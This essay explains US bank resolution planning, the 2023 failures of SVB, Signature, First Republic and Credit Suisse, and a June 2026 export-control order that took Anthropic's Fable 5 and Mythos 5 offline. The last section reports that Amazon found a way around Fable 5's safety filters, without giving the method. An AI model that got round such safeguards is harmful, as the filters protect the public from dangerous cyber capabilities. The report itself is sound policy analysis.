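The term "living will" covers two kinds of plan. The parent of a failed American bank normally goes through bankruptcy, and the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banking groups to explain how they would handle that. Large insured banks would go into receivership instead, and a separate FDIC rule requires them to submit plans that would help the FDIC act as receiver.

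### A plan for the group and a plan for the bank

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires each group to plan for its own "rapid and orderly resolution" in case it fails or comes close to failing. The plan has to work under the bankruptcy code without extraordinary government help, so it can't depend on a loan from the Orderly Liquidation Fund.

No statute expressly requires bank plans. The FDIC introduced them in 2011 under its general powers. Jonathan Gould, the current Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, doubts that those powers extend that far. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he also argued that only group plans make sense in principle. The managers of a bankrupt company usually propose a plan to the court, so it makes sense for them to think about it beforehand. The managers of a bank in receivership have no such role, so Gould thinks the FDIC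 has been handing its own work to the banks.

The Federal Reserve sets out the filing schedule for group plans, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, explains the FDIC's rule as it stood in January 2026:

| | Group plan | Bank plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The parent goes bankrupt | The bank goes into FDIC receivership |
| Who files | Large American banking groups, and foreign banks with American operations | Insured banks with at least $50 billion in assets |
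| How often | The eight largest American groups every two years, others every three | Banks owned by the eight largest groups every two years, others every three |
| Shorter versions | Abbreviated plans from less complex groups | "Informational" filings from banks with less than $100 billion |
| Who reviews it | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC together | The FDIC |

The eight largest banking groups submit a group plan one year and a bank plan the next. United Fidelity was far too small for either rule to apply.

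The two duties overlap awkwardly for the eight because all of them plan to use single point of entry, in which only the parent fails and the bank stays open. In October 2025 Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, asked whether their banks should keep filing plans for a receivership that the group plan is meant to avoid. One answer is that a bank plan would matter most if the group plan failed. Hill's question applies less to smaller groups whose strategy puts the bank into receivership, and the FDIC has called the plans from their banks "valuable".

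### What each part of a plan is for

A group plan starts from the group's critical operations, such as processing payments for other banks. The group has to work out which companies, staff, software and memberships in payment systems each operation depends on. American Express' *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025) has a 27-page public section with chapters on its important legal entities, main businesses and information systems. Most of the detail in such plans is confidential.

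Plans map a group's legal entities because managers run the group by line of business, while a bankruptcy court deals with individual companies. A payments business may have its customer contracts in one company, its staff in another and its software in a third. If any of the three fails, the business may stop. Regulators have pushed groups to simplify these structures, and Gould says some have reshaped themselves as a result.

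Many banking groups keep their computer systems and support staff in a single company that serves all the others. If that company depends on the parent for cash, it could run out of money within weeks of the parent's bankruptcy. Groups usually prevent this by giving it written contracts with its sister companies and enough cash of its own to keep paying its staff. Contracts with outside suppliers need terms that stop a supplier from leaving only because the parent has failed.

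Living wills cover swaps and similar contracts at greater length. Even when these contracts include a stay, the largest groups must show how they could wind down thousands of them over months without running out of money.

Cash is the hardest part. Suppose a group has two subsidiaries that must keep operating after their parent goes bankrupt:

| | Cash it has | Cash it will need | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
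| American bank | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| London securities firm | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Both together | 95 | 90 | +5 |

The group seems to have enough cash, but the London firm will run out unless the bank can send it 15. American supervisors may well refuse to let an insured bank send money abroad during a crisis. The plan therefore has to estimate each subsidiary's cash needs separately, and the group has to hold that cash in advance, either at the subsidiary or at the parent, which can send it where it is needed.

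The parent also has to file for bankruptcy while enough money is left. If the group starts a crisis with 150 in cash, loses 10 a day and needs 90 after filing, its directors have six days to act. The agencies call that 90 the "resolution liquidity execution need", and there is a similar figure for capital. The largest groups use these figures in their internal rules to set thresholds that prompt the board to consider bankruptcy.

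Gould used to check such models for banks, and he calls them "highly assumptions-driven". In the example, if the subsidiaries need 120, the directors have only three days. An estimate that is too high is also costly, because the group has to hold the extra cash every day in case it fails.

Plans also identify parts of the business that the group or the FDIC could sell separately, and anything that might hold up the sale. A bank plan is supposed to make a quick sale easier, so the bank must be able to fill a virtual data room with accurate records. A run can leave the FDIC only two or three days to prepare a sale, so officials planned to test in 2026 how fast large banks could fill a data room, after giving each about 30 days' notice. The FDIC left out of these tests the banks owned by the eight largest groups, whose capabilities it tests through the group plans.

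### Shortcomings, deficiencies and penalties

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC grade group plans using two terms. A deficiency is a weakness that could undermine the feasibility of the plan. A shortcoming is a weakness that raises questions about feasibility but is less serious. Both agencies must agree before a weakness counts as a deficiency. Only deficiencies lead to penalties under the Dodd-Frank Act, and the penalties come in stages:

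- The agencies find that the plan is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The group must then submit a revised plan, normally within 90 days.
- If the revised plan does not fix the deficiencies, the agencies may jointly impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements, or restrict the group's growth, activities or operations.
- If the group still has not fixed them two years later, the agencies may order it to sell assets or businesses. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary.

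A group usually has until its next plan to fix a shortcoming. One of Gould's complaints is that the word "shortcoming" does not appear in the statute.

Under a rule adopted in June 2024, the FDIC (2024) can find a bank's own plan not credible, and a bank that violates the rule may face enforcement action.

When a group fails, the Dodd-Frank Act lets a bankruptcy court or a receiver ignore the group's plan, even if it was approved.

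### How the largest groups have fared

The first group plans arrived in 2012. Gould describes the next four years as chaotic. Regulators added new requirements for the 2013 plans a few months before the deadline, then moved the deadline to October. They sent their comments in August 2014, told the groups to skip that year's plans, and had to clarify the comments in February 2015. The groups filed again that July.

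In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected five of the eight plans, from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone also rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, but both agencies must reject a plan before it can lead to penalties. By December, four of the five groups had fixed their deficiencies. Wells Fargo had not, so the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banks or acquiring nonbank subsidiaries. They lifted the ban in April 2017, after it revised its plan again. This appears to be the only time they have used their power to penalize a group, and they have never ordered one to sell anything.

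Later reviews were milder. In June 2024 the agencies found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to unwind their derivatives (swaps and similar contracts). The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve did not, so it counted only as a shortcoming.

On 22 May 2026 the agencies announced that all four groups had fixed these problems. The agencies had reviewed the 2025 plans of the eight largest American groups and 56 foreign ones and found no shortcomings or deficiencies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* (2026) pointed out that the letters did not direct the eight American groups on how to refine their capabilities further, but left each group to examine its own.

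Rejections fell from five to none in ten years. The groups have done a great deal of work on their plans in that time, but the regulators have also become more lenient, and the grades alone don't show how much each contributed. None of the eight groups has failed since they submitted their first plans.

Gould abstained from the FDIC's vote on the May letters. In a statement from the OCC (2026), he called them "relatively benign" but the process behind them "extralegal", because the agencies kept adding requirements through letters to banks. In 2024, they had told the eight groups to develop an "assurance framework", a system for checking that their capabilities work. In the 2026 letters, the agencies also discussed "contingency strategies" for supporting critical operations if a bankrupt group has much less money than its plan assumed. Gould objected to this extra planning because a failure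 will "almost certainly not" follow the plan. But if a huge group's failure is unlikely to go as planned, a fallback for a cash shortage seems sensible.

### The letter to American Express

The agencies sent the next letters on 29 September 2026 to 15 organizations that had filed plans in October 2025. Five were American and ten foreign, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The agencies again found no deficiencies, but they had doubts about whether American Express's plan was feasible, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*. They had prepared a template letter for firms with plans due in October 2025, but the Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) shows that American Express got its own letter.

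*OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026) explains why Gould voted against the feedback letter. The letter told the company to address significant concerns about its strategy, but did not describe them in detail or explain what would happen if it did not. Because the agencies did not call the concerns a shortcoming, American Express could not tell how serious its position was. The agencies could still take harsher action after its next plan, normally due in 2028. Gould thought the surest ways to avoid such action were costly and unsuitable for the company, and he objected to regulators even raising the possibility of a large restructuring in this way.

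His complaint about vagueness is persuasive. The grades exist partly to tell a company where it stands, and expressing serious doubt without assigning a grade defeats that purpose. But if the agencies really doubted that the plan would work, American Express was better off hearing about it two years before its next plan was due, preferably with an explanation.

Gould also wants to exempt smaller groups. Dodd-Frank now requires plans from groups with at least $250 billion in assets, but the agencies' joint rule covers some below that threshold. American Express is above it, so it would still have to file. Gould argues that the law does not require the agencies to send such a company comments unrelated to financial stability.

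### Would anyone use these plans?

More broadly, Gould thinks the plans are of little use in a crisis. Teams at the banks and the agencies spend months or years on each one, but he thinks the result is a record of compliance that no director or official could easily consult while a bank was failing. He points out that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse followed its plan in 2023. He also blames a "resolution planning industry" of consultants, lawyers and specialist departments for keeping the process going, and admits that he was part of it, having helped to write some of the plans before he became Comptroller.

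The plans also affect healthy banks. A group that holds extra cash in London, or splits a profitable business to make it easier to sell, bears the cost every year even if it never fails. Gould thinks that banks should organize themselves to serve customers and that planning to fail is not part of banking.

Some of his criticism concerns procedure. Federal agencies must normally publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments before it takes effect. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC instead issued "guidance" to the eight largest groups in April 2016, when they rejected five of the groups' plans. The groups followed it closely because they needed their 2017 plans to pass. The agencies did not ask for public comments on much the same guidance until 2018, and they made it final in 2019. Even people who like the content of the guidance might agree that the agencies should have asked for comments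 first.

Gould's evidence that planning has made the FDIC worse at its job is weaker. He cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that resolving failed banks has cost at least an extra $45 billion over fifteen years, $41 billion of it because of new inefficiencies. Gould worries that planning contributed. But by his own account the increase began with the financial crisis, several years before any bank filed a plan, and most of the banks that failed then were much too small to need one.

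The FDIC's inspector general offered a different explanation in December 2024. It found that the agency was not ready enough to resolve large regional banks and that the banks' plans needed improvement. It attributed these problems partly to a pause in filings from 2018 to 2021 and partly to a shortage of staff to review them. On this view, the plans were weak because the FDIC had neglected them, which is as much a reason to do them properly as to abandon them.

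The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, is the most prominent defender of resolution planning. Its international standards call for a plan for every bank whose failure could threaten the financial system. After the failures of 2023, it judged the framework sound but urged authorities to get better at using it. The best argument for resolution planning is that much of a plan's value does not depend on anyone following it. If a group's swaps contain a stay and its service company has its own cash, these will help in a bankruptcy, a Title II receivership or a hurried sale. This argument gives less support to the plans' long accounts of a hypothetical failure.

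In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), the economists Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina tried to measure how investors responded to group plans. They compared banks subject to the requirement with weighted mixtures of other banks that had behaved similarly before it. They found that the requirement raised a bank's annual cost of funding by about 0.22 percentage points, or $2.2 billion a year for a bank with $1 trillion in funding. The effect was stronger for the banks that mattered most to the financial system, and came mainly from the cost of equity. The cost of deposits hardly changed.

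Cetorelli and Traina interpret this to mean that investors had expected the government to rescue these banks and began to doubt it. This fits the finding about deposits, since insured depositors had little reason to care whether the government would rescue a bank. But regulators were imposing several other new rules on the largest banks in the same years, so the effects are difficult to separate. Higher funding costs also show at most that investors thought they might lose money, which doesn't mean the plans would work.

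### Data instead of narratives

Hill is less hostile to planning than Gould, but wants it to produce different things. He draws the same distinction between the two duties. *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework* quotes him as describing group plans as focused on financial stability, and the bank rule on "the operational aspects of executing a resolution". He thinks this requires current information about the bank more than the bank's opinion of how the FDIC should sell it.

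Hill therefore opposed the 2024 rule when he was the FDIC's vice chairman. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule* (Hill, 2024), he accepted that the 2023 bank failures had shown the importance of setting up a data room quickly, but he thought the rule went far beyond such lessons. The rule also steered banks toward strategies based on a bridge bank, which he considers a poor outcome.

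Once he was in charge, Hill cut back the requirements without changing the rule. In April 2025 the FDIC waived several of them, including the invented failure scenario and the need to plan around a bridge bank. Hill said the remaining information should help the FDIC sell a large bank over a weekend or run it briefly while looking for a buyer.

In June 2026 the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose making the changes permanent and going further, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) gives the details. The threshold would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which would release 16 of the 48 banks now covered. The rest would all file every three years, and would no longer publish part of what they file. More than half of the required contents would go, including:

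- the bank's strategy for its own resolution
- its estimate of what it would be worth in a failure
- its analysis of the effects on the economy
- its account of which parts a buyer could take separately, and what might prevent this.

The FDIC would ask for some new facts instead. Each bank would have to map its computer systems and list the times of day when it finishes processing deposits and loans, because officials closing a bank need to know when they can still stop or redirect a payment. It would also have to identify important staff who work for both the bank and an affiliate, since a buyer might otherwise lose them. Finally, it would have to describe its subsidiaries' swaps and similar contracts, which complicated some of the FDIC's decisions in 2023.

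Under the proposed rule, the FDIC would stop testing banks' capabilities and grading plans as credible or not. It would check only whether a bank had supplied what the rule requires. A companion proposal would instead lower deposit insurance premiums for a bank that can fill a data room within a set time and give the FDIC access to the systems it would need. Gould (2026), in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, called this idea "creative" and voted for both proposals, though he wants the final rule to cut more.

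The change would bring the United States closer to the European Union, where the authorities write the resolution plans and banks supply the information. This seems right, because the authorities will make the decisions when a bank fails. But the FDIC would have to do the analysis that banks used to do. For example, a bank would still describe how it relies on its affiliates, but would no longer have to identify what would go wrong if someone separated them. If the FDIC has too few staff to work this out, nobody may notice the problem until the weekend of the sale. The expected savings are also modest for banks of this size. The FDIC estimates them at about $68 million across all the affected banks, averaged over 12 years.

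The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the FDIC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December. It has excused all currently covered banks from filing in 2027. Under the proposal, the first new submissions would be due at least 270 days after a final rule takes effect, according to KPMG (2026), so the next bank plans will probably not arrive before 2028.

Group plans continue for now, and the eight largest groups must file again in 2027 (regreport.info, *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks' 2025 resolution plans*, 2026). Gould would keep group plans because the law requires them, but thinks one every five to ten years would be enough. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, Hill said in May 2026 only that he expected to discuss changes to the process with the Federal Reserve.

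## Did the plans work when large banks failed in 2023?

Three large American banks failed between March and May 2023, and Swiss authorities arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse during the same period. In all four cases, most of the business survived under a new owner, but the living wills seem to have contributed little. Officials relied on ordinary FDIC receivership, an emergency exception to the least-cost test and, in Switzerland, a hurried merger.

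### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Most of its deposits were in business accounts far above the insurance limit. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose.

| March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities it has sold, and a plan to raise capital |
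| Thursday 9, morning | Most observers still expect the bank to survive |
| Thursday 9, during the day | Customers try to withdraw $42 billion |
| Thursday 9, night | Officials are deciding whether to close the bank on Friday morning or Friday evening |
| Friday 10, during business hours | California closes the bank, and the FDIC moves the insured deposits to a temporary bank |
| Sunday 12, by evening | Federal officials guarantee all deposits |
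| Monday 13 | A bridge bank opens with all the deposits |
| Sunday 26 | The FDIC announces a sale to First Citizens |

Thursday's withdrawals averaged more than $1 million a second if customers made them over ten hours. *Game's the Same, Just Got More Fierce* compares the run with the one at Washington Mutual, whose failure in 2008 is the largest in American history. Washington Mutual lost $2.8 billion in deposits on its worst day, which is a fifteenth of what customers withdrew on Thursday.

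SVB expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Withdrawals over the two days would have totaled about 80 percent of the $175 billion in deposits it held at the end of 2022. By comparison, the Chicago bank Continental Illinois lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days during its 1984 run, according to Zhang.

SVB could not meet its "cash letter", the list of checks and other transactions that the Federal Reserve sends a bank each day to settle. Regulators had helped it try to move collateral so that it could borrow, but it still could not pay, according to the California regulator's order, quoted in Fortune (2023).

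Officials prefer to close a bank on a Friday evening because a closure during the day can leave payments half finished. In 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt Bank in the middle of the working day. Herstatt had received currency from other banks but had not yet paid for it, and banks around the world began holding back payments. Keeping SVB open until evening would probably have been worse than closing it during the day, because the quickest customers could have taken the remaining cash.

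The FDIC first planned a deposit payoff and put SVB's insured deposits into a temporary bank, the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara. This protected only about $14 billion of the roughly $119 billion left in SVB, because about 88 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Companies that kept their payroll money at SVB would have had to wait for payments from the receivership.

### Guaranteeing every deposit

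By Sunday evening, officials had abandoned that approach. The Treasury Secretary invoked the systemic risk exception, which allowed the FDIC to protect the uninsured deposits too.

The exception comes from the same 1991 law as the least-cost test. It applies if the Secretary finds that following the test would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that some other action would prevent or reduce the harm. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must first recommend using the exception in writing, and the Secretary must consult the President. These approvals are much like those required under Title II, but no judge is involved. Since 2010, officials have been able to use the exception only for a bank that is already in receivership, so they can't use it to keep a failing bank open.

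Both boards voted unanimously to recommend using the exception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review each use, and its *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) sets out the regulators' reasoning. They expected that if SVB's uninsured depositors lost money, uninsured depositors at other banks would rush to withdraw theirs. Those banks would run short of cash and lend less, and companies with frozen accounts would miss payrolls. Investors would then lose confidence in similar banks, and the wider economy would suffer.

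Regulators had evidence that this was starting to happen. On the Friday that SVB closed, several other banks with large uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals, and Treasury staff learned of more runs over the weekend. On Sunday the Federal Reserve also announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent banks money for up to a year against their securities so that they could pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss.

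GAO concluded that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability. Deposits at banks outside the 25 largest fell for two weeks and then began to recover. But the cost of insuring against defaults by regional banks kept rising until the end of March, so the guarantee did not restore confidence immediately. The lending program began at the same time as the guarantee, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

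The law requires the FDIC to recover any loss caused by the exception through a special charge on the banking industry. But depositors at large banks may expect the same treatment next time and take less care about where they put their money. Uninsured depositors at the small Georgia bank that failed in May 2026 got no such guarantee.

### Signature and First Republic

New York State closed Signature Bank on Sunday 12 March, two days after SVB. Signature lent mainly against commercial property and did a lot of business with cryptocurrency firms. Its customers had withdrawn roughly $17 billion on Friday, about six times what Washington Mutual's customers withdrew on its worst day. The systemic risk exception also covered Signature.

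First Republic lasted until 1 May. It borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve to replace the deposits it was losing, and the FDIC had more than seven weeks after SVB's failure to prepare. California closed the bank early on a Monday, after a weekend of bidding, and JPMorgan Chase bought it the same day. Carpenter and Contino give the buyers and the FDIC's first estimates of the cost:

| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
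|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $209 billion | $110 billion | About $229 billion |
| Method | Bridge bank, then sale to First Citizens | Bridge bank, then sale to Flagstar | Immediate sale to JPMorgan Chase |
| Systemic risk exception | Yes | Yes | No |
| First estimate of cost to the insurance fund | $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Cost as a share of assets | 9.6% | 2.3% | 5.7% |

The FDIC later lowered some of these estimates. By late April it put the loss on Signature at $2.4 billion, according to the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023). By September the estimate for SVB was $16.1 billion, beSpacific reported.

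First Republic's failure came closest to the FDIC's normal procedure. JPMorgan took all the deposits, so uninsured depositors lost nothing and officials did not need the exception. The drawback was that JPMorgan, already the country's biggest bank with more than $3.6 trillion in assets, grew even larger.

### What the bridge banks cost

Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, argued in 2023 that the agency should have sold SVB the same way. According to American Banker's *FDIC's Hill*, he thought regulators should have tried harder to find a buyer immediately, perhaps with the White House's help. He thought the long public search had damaged the bank's reputation and that any buyer would inherit the damage.

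Hill (2025), in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, compared a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube". Once SVB reopened as a bridge bank, depositors kept withdrawing money and customers moved their business elsewhere, even though the government had guaranteed every deposit. The FDIC therefore had less to sell each day. Depositors also withdrew almost $3 billion from IndyMac, a California lender that failed in 2008, in the two weeks after it reopened under the FDIC.

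The bridge banks also borrowed from the Federal Reserve to pay departing customers. Including the debt First Republic had run up before it failed, the FDIC as receiver owed $273 billion and took nearly nine months to repay it. The Federal Reserve charged an extra percentage point of interest as a penalty, which alone cost the insurance fund about $1 billion. First Republic never had a bridge bank, so bridge banks were not responsible for all of this.

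The cost estimates do not show that a weekend sale is always cheaper. Signature cost the fund less than half as much as First Republic relative to its size, even though it spent time as a bridge bank. The cost of a failure also depends on how much value the bank's loans and bonds have lost, and on what buyers will pay for its customers. The evidence on withdrawals supports Hill's argument better, because it shows a bank losing value after it was closed.

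It is doubtful whether the FDIC could have sold SVB in one weekend. Potential buyers have told the agency that it is very hard to bid on a failed bank at such short notice. The FDIC's software for comparing bids was another obstacle, because staff often needed days to run it. Hill says a new version takes hours.

### Credit Suisse

Fears about banks spread from the United States to Credit Suisse, which had suffered years of scandals and poor results. Unlike the three American banks, it was on the international list of banks whose failure would do the most damage. Its supervisor, FINMA, had prepared a single point of entry resolution. A year before the collapse, FINMA approved the bank's emergency plans and called them "effective and ready to implement", though some work on valuation and restructuring remained.

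On Sunday 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities instead announced that UBS, the country's other huge bank, would take over Credit Suisse. According to Zhang, the central bank provided $108 billion in cash and the government agreed to cover about $10 billion of losses. Shareholders got no vote, and when Credit Suisse's directors objected to the terms, the authorities threatened to remove them.

The Financial Stability Board later concluded that Swiss authorities could have carried out the planned resolution. They preferred the merger because it offered immediate certainty. They worried about how imposing losses on bondholders would affect other banks, and whether customers would trust a restructured Credit Suisse that remained independent.

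The plan also posed a legal problem because it involved turning bonds into shares, and Americans owned some of the bonds. Hill cites the Board's finding that staff at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission expected legal challenges under American securities law. The plan was therefore less ready than FINMA's approval suggested.

The merger also created legal problems. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off 16.5 billion Swiss francs of additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, whose terms allow a write-off when the bank is in serious trouble. Shareholders normally rank below bondholders, but the shareholders received UBS shares and the AT1 bondholders got nothing. FINMA based the order partly on an emergency ordinance the government had issued for the rescue.

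About 3,000 investors challenged the write-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025). In a test case decided on 1 October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off had no legal basis and revoked FINMA's order (the court's press release, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025)). It found that Credit Suisse had enough capital in March 2023 and that the event that the bonds' terms required for a write-off had not occurred. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reported that the court also held the relevant article of the emergency ordinance unconstitutional.

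This was a partial decision that left open whether to reverse the write-off. FINMA (2025) announced it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The lower court then suspended the other bond cases until the appeal is over, according to its notice *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025). The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

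The Swiss government has done better in related cases. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to cut the bonuses of senior Credit Suisse managers. The Federal Administrative Court had ruled that officials could only suspend the bonuses temporarily, but the Supreme Court found this reading of the law too narrow. The Supreme Court had also rejected a claim for damages against the state (Feller and Frey's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026)). A US appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland because the country had acted as a regulator and not as a private investor (Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026)). These rulings suggest that the Supreme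 Court may interpret emergency powers broadly, but the bond case also depends on the wording of the bonds.

American and Swiss officials both departed from their usual rules over a weekend. The Americans issued their guarantee under an exception that Congress had written decades earlier, which required set votes and a later audit. The Swiss relied partly on rules they had only just made, and more than three years later they still don't know whether those rules were valid.

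### Why did officials leave the plans unused?

Zhang criticizes living wills for the same two reasons he criticizes Title II. He says that both focus on one company and that officials fear using an untested procedure. He thinks only a measure that covers the whole system can calm depositors everywhere, as deposit insurance did after 1933 and the Federal Reserve's lending did in 2008 and 2023.

Officials are more fearful, he argues, because they can't easily tell at first whether they face a single failure or a general panic. SVB looked like a special case because more than 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured and more than 40 percent of its assets were in bonds it intended to hold to maturity. But higher interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. Wealthy investors were also publicly demanding a rescue. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman had called for one by Thursday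 night, and on Friday the investor David Sacks urged officials to act before markets opened on Monday.

SVB filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in 2022. It was a bank plan, written for an FDIC receivership, and listed a sale of the whole bank or of its parts as options. The FDIC eventually sold most of the bank to First Citizens, so Zhang's claim that American regulators "threw out the resolution playbook" is only partly fair. Officials did set aside the least-cost test that weekend. The plan's main weakness was that it did not help the FDIC find a buyer in two days.

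It is less clear what plans Signature and First Republic had on file. Both had more than $100 billion in assets, large enough for the FDIC's rule to apply, but no plan appears to have influenced either sale.

Title II was also a poor fit for SVB, because officials could have used it only on the parent company, and almost all of the parent's business was inside the bank. The parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy a week after the bank closed.

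Credit Suisse is much better evidence for Zhang's view. It had an approved plan of the right kind, and he considers its troubles specific to one bank, so his argument about general panics can't explain the Swiss decision. Fear of an untested procedure can explain it, but so can the unresolved problem with American securities law. The two explanations are hard to separate because officials had good reason to fear a procedure with a known legal gap.

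Official reviews put more weight on supervision and preparation. GAO blamed the failures of SVB and Signature on rapid growth, unstable deposits and poor risk management. SVB's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent for similar banks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors consider future risks as well as financial indicators. Banking Dive reported that the FDIC's inspector general, who judged the agency unready for large failures, also found that it had not fully met its technology needs.

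These findings are compatible with Zhang's, but the two suggest different remedies. If the FDIC was unprepared, better staff, software and data should help. If officials are afraid to try something new, they need practice. Zhang's best evidence for practice comes from the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs during the 2008 crisis but launched thirteen in two months in 2020, when it had earlier programs to copy.

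In the American cases, the FDIC used receivership, bridge banks and sales to healthy banks, as it had many times before. These methods worked even though the banks were much larger than usual. The banks' own plans seem to have mattered far less than the powers and routines that officials already had.

But four failures in eight weeks are weak evidence about planning in general. They were not independent, since the same rise in interest rates hurt many banks and each failure alarmed customers elsewhere. Nobody has yet closed a bank as large as Credit Suisse according to its plan, so there is no planned closure to compare with the improvised one. First Republic's sale went more smoothly than SVB's, but that could be because the FDIC had seven weeks to prepare for it, the Federal Reserve's lending program was already running, and the largest bank in the country was willing to buy.

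## Who can order an AI system to stop today?

The Comptroller can close national banks, but no American official has a similar general power to stop AI systems. In June 2026, however, the government used export law to get two AI models taken offline within a day.

### The June 2026 order

The models belonged to Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organizations that defend computer systems. The underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Fable 5 came with filters meant to block dangerous requests.

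According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the evening of 11 June that it had found a way around those filters. At least five other companies also called officials, who spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, a source at the company said, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the government set its deadline.

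The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It did not require Anthropic to switch either model off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### Was access to a model an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Such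 a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment a new rule normally needs.

The main difficulty is that a person who uses Fable 5 from abroad receives the model's answers but not its weights, which stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

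The government could argue that access to a model can pass on some of what its weights contain, because someone can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. It could also use the theory in Rozenshtein's (2026) *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some of a model's answers might qualify as technology under export rules, which define the term to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "facially plausible". But his theory fits a ban on certain dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign access, which the government could justify only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

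Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the security risk was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the problem as far more serious and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, denied that a phone call had prompted the order. S&P Global quotes him as saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers from the center later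 agreed that even the original safeguards were extremely strong.

Anthropic wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An "is informed" letter falls well short of that. A bank's directors can read the grounds for closing it in the U.S. Code in advance, but Anthropic could not have looked up what would make its model too dangerous to offer.

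### How the models came back

Access returned in three steps. On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on release standards. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

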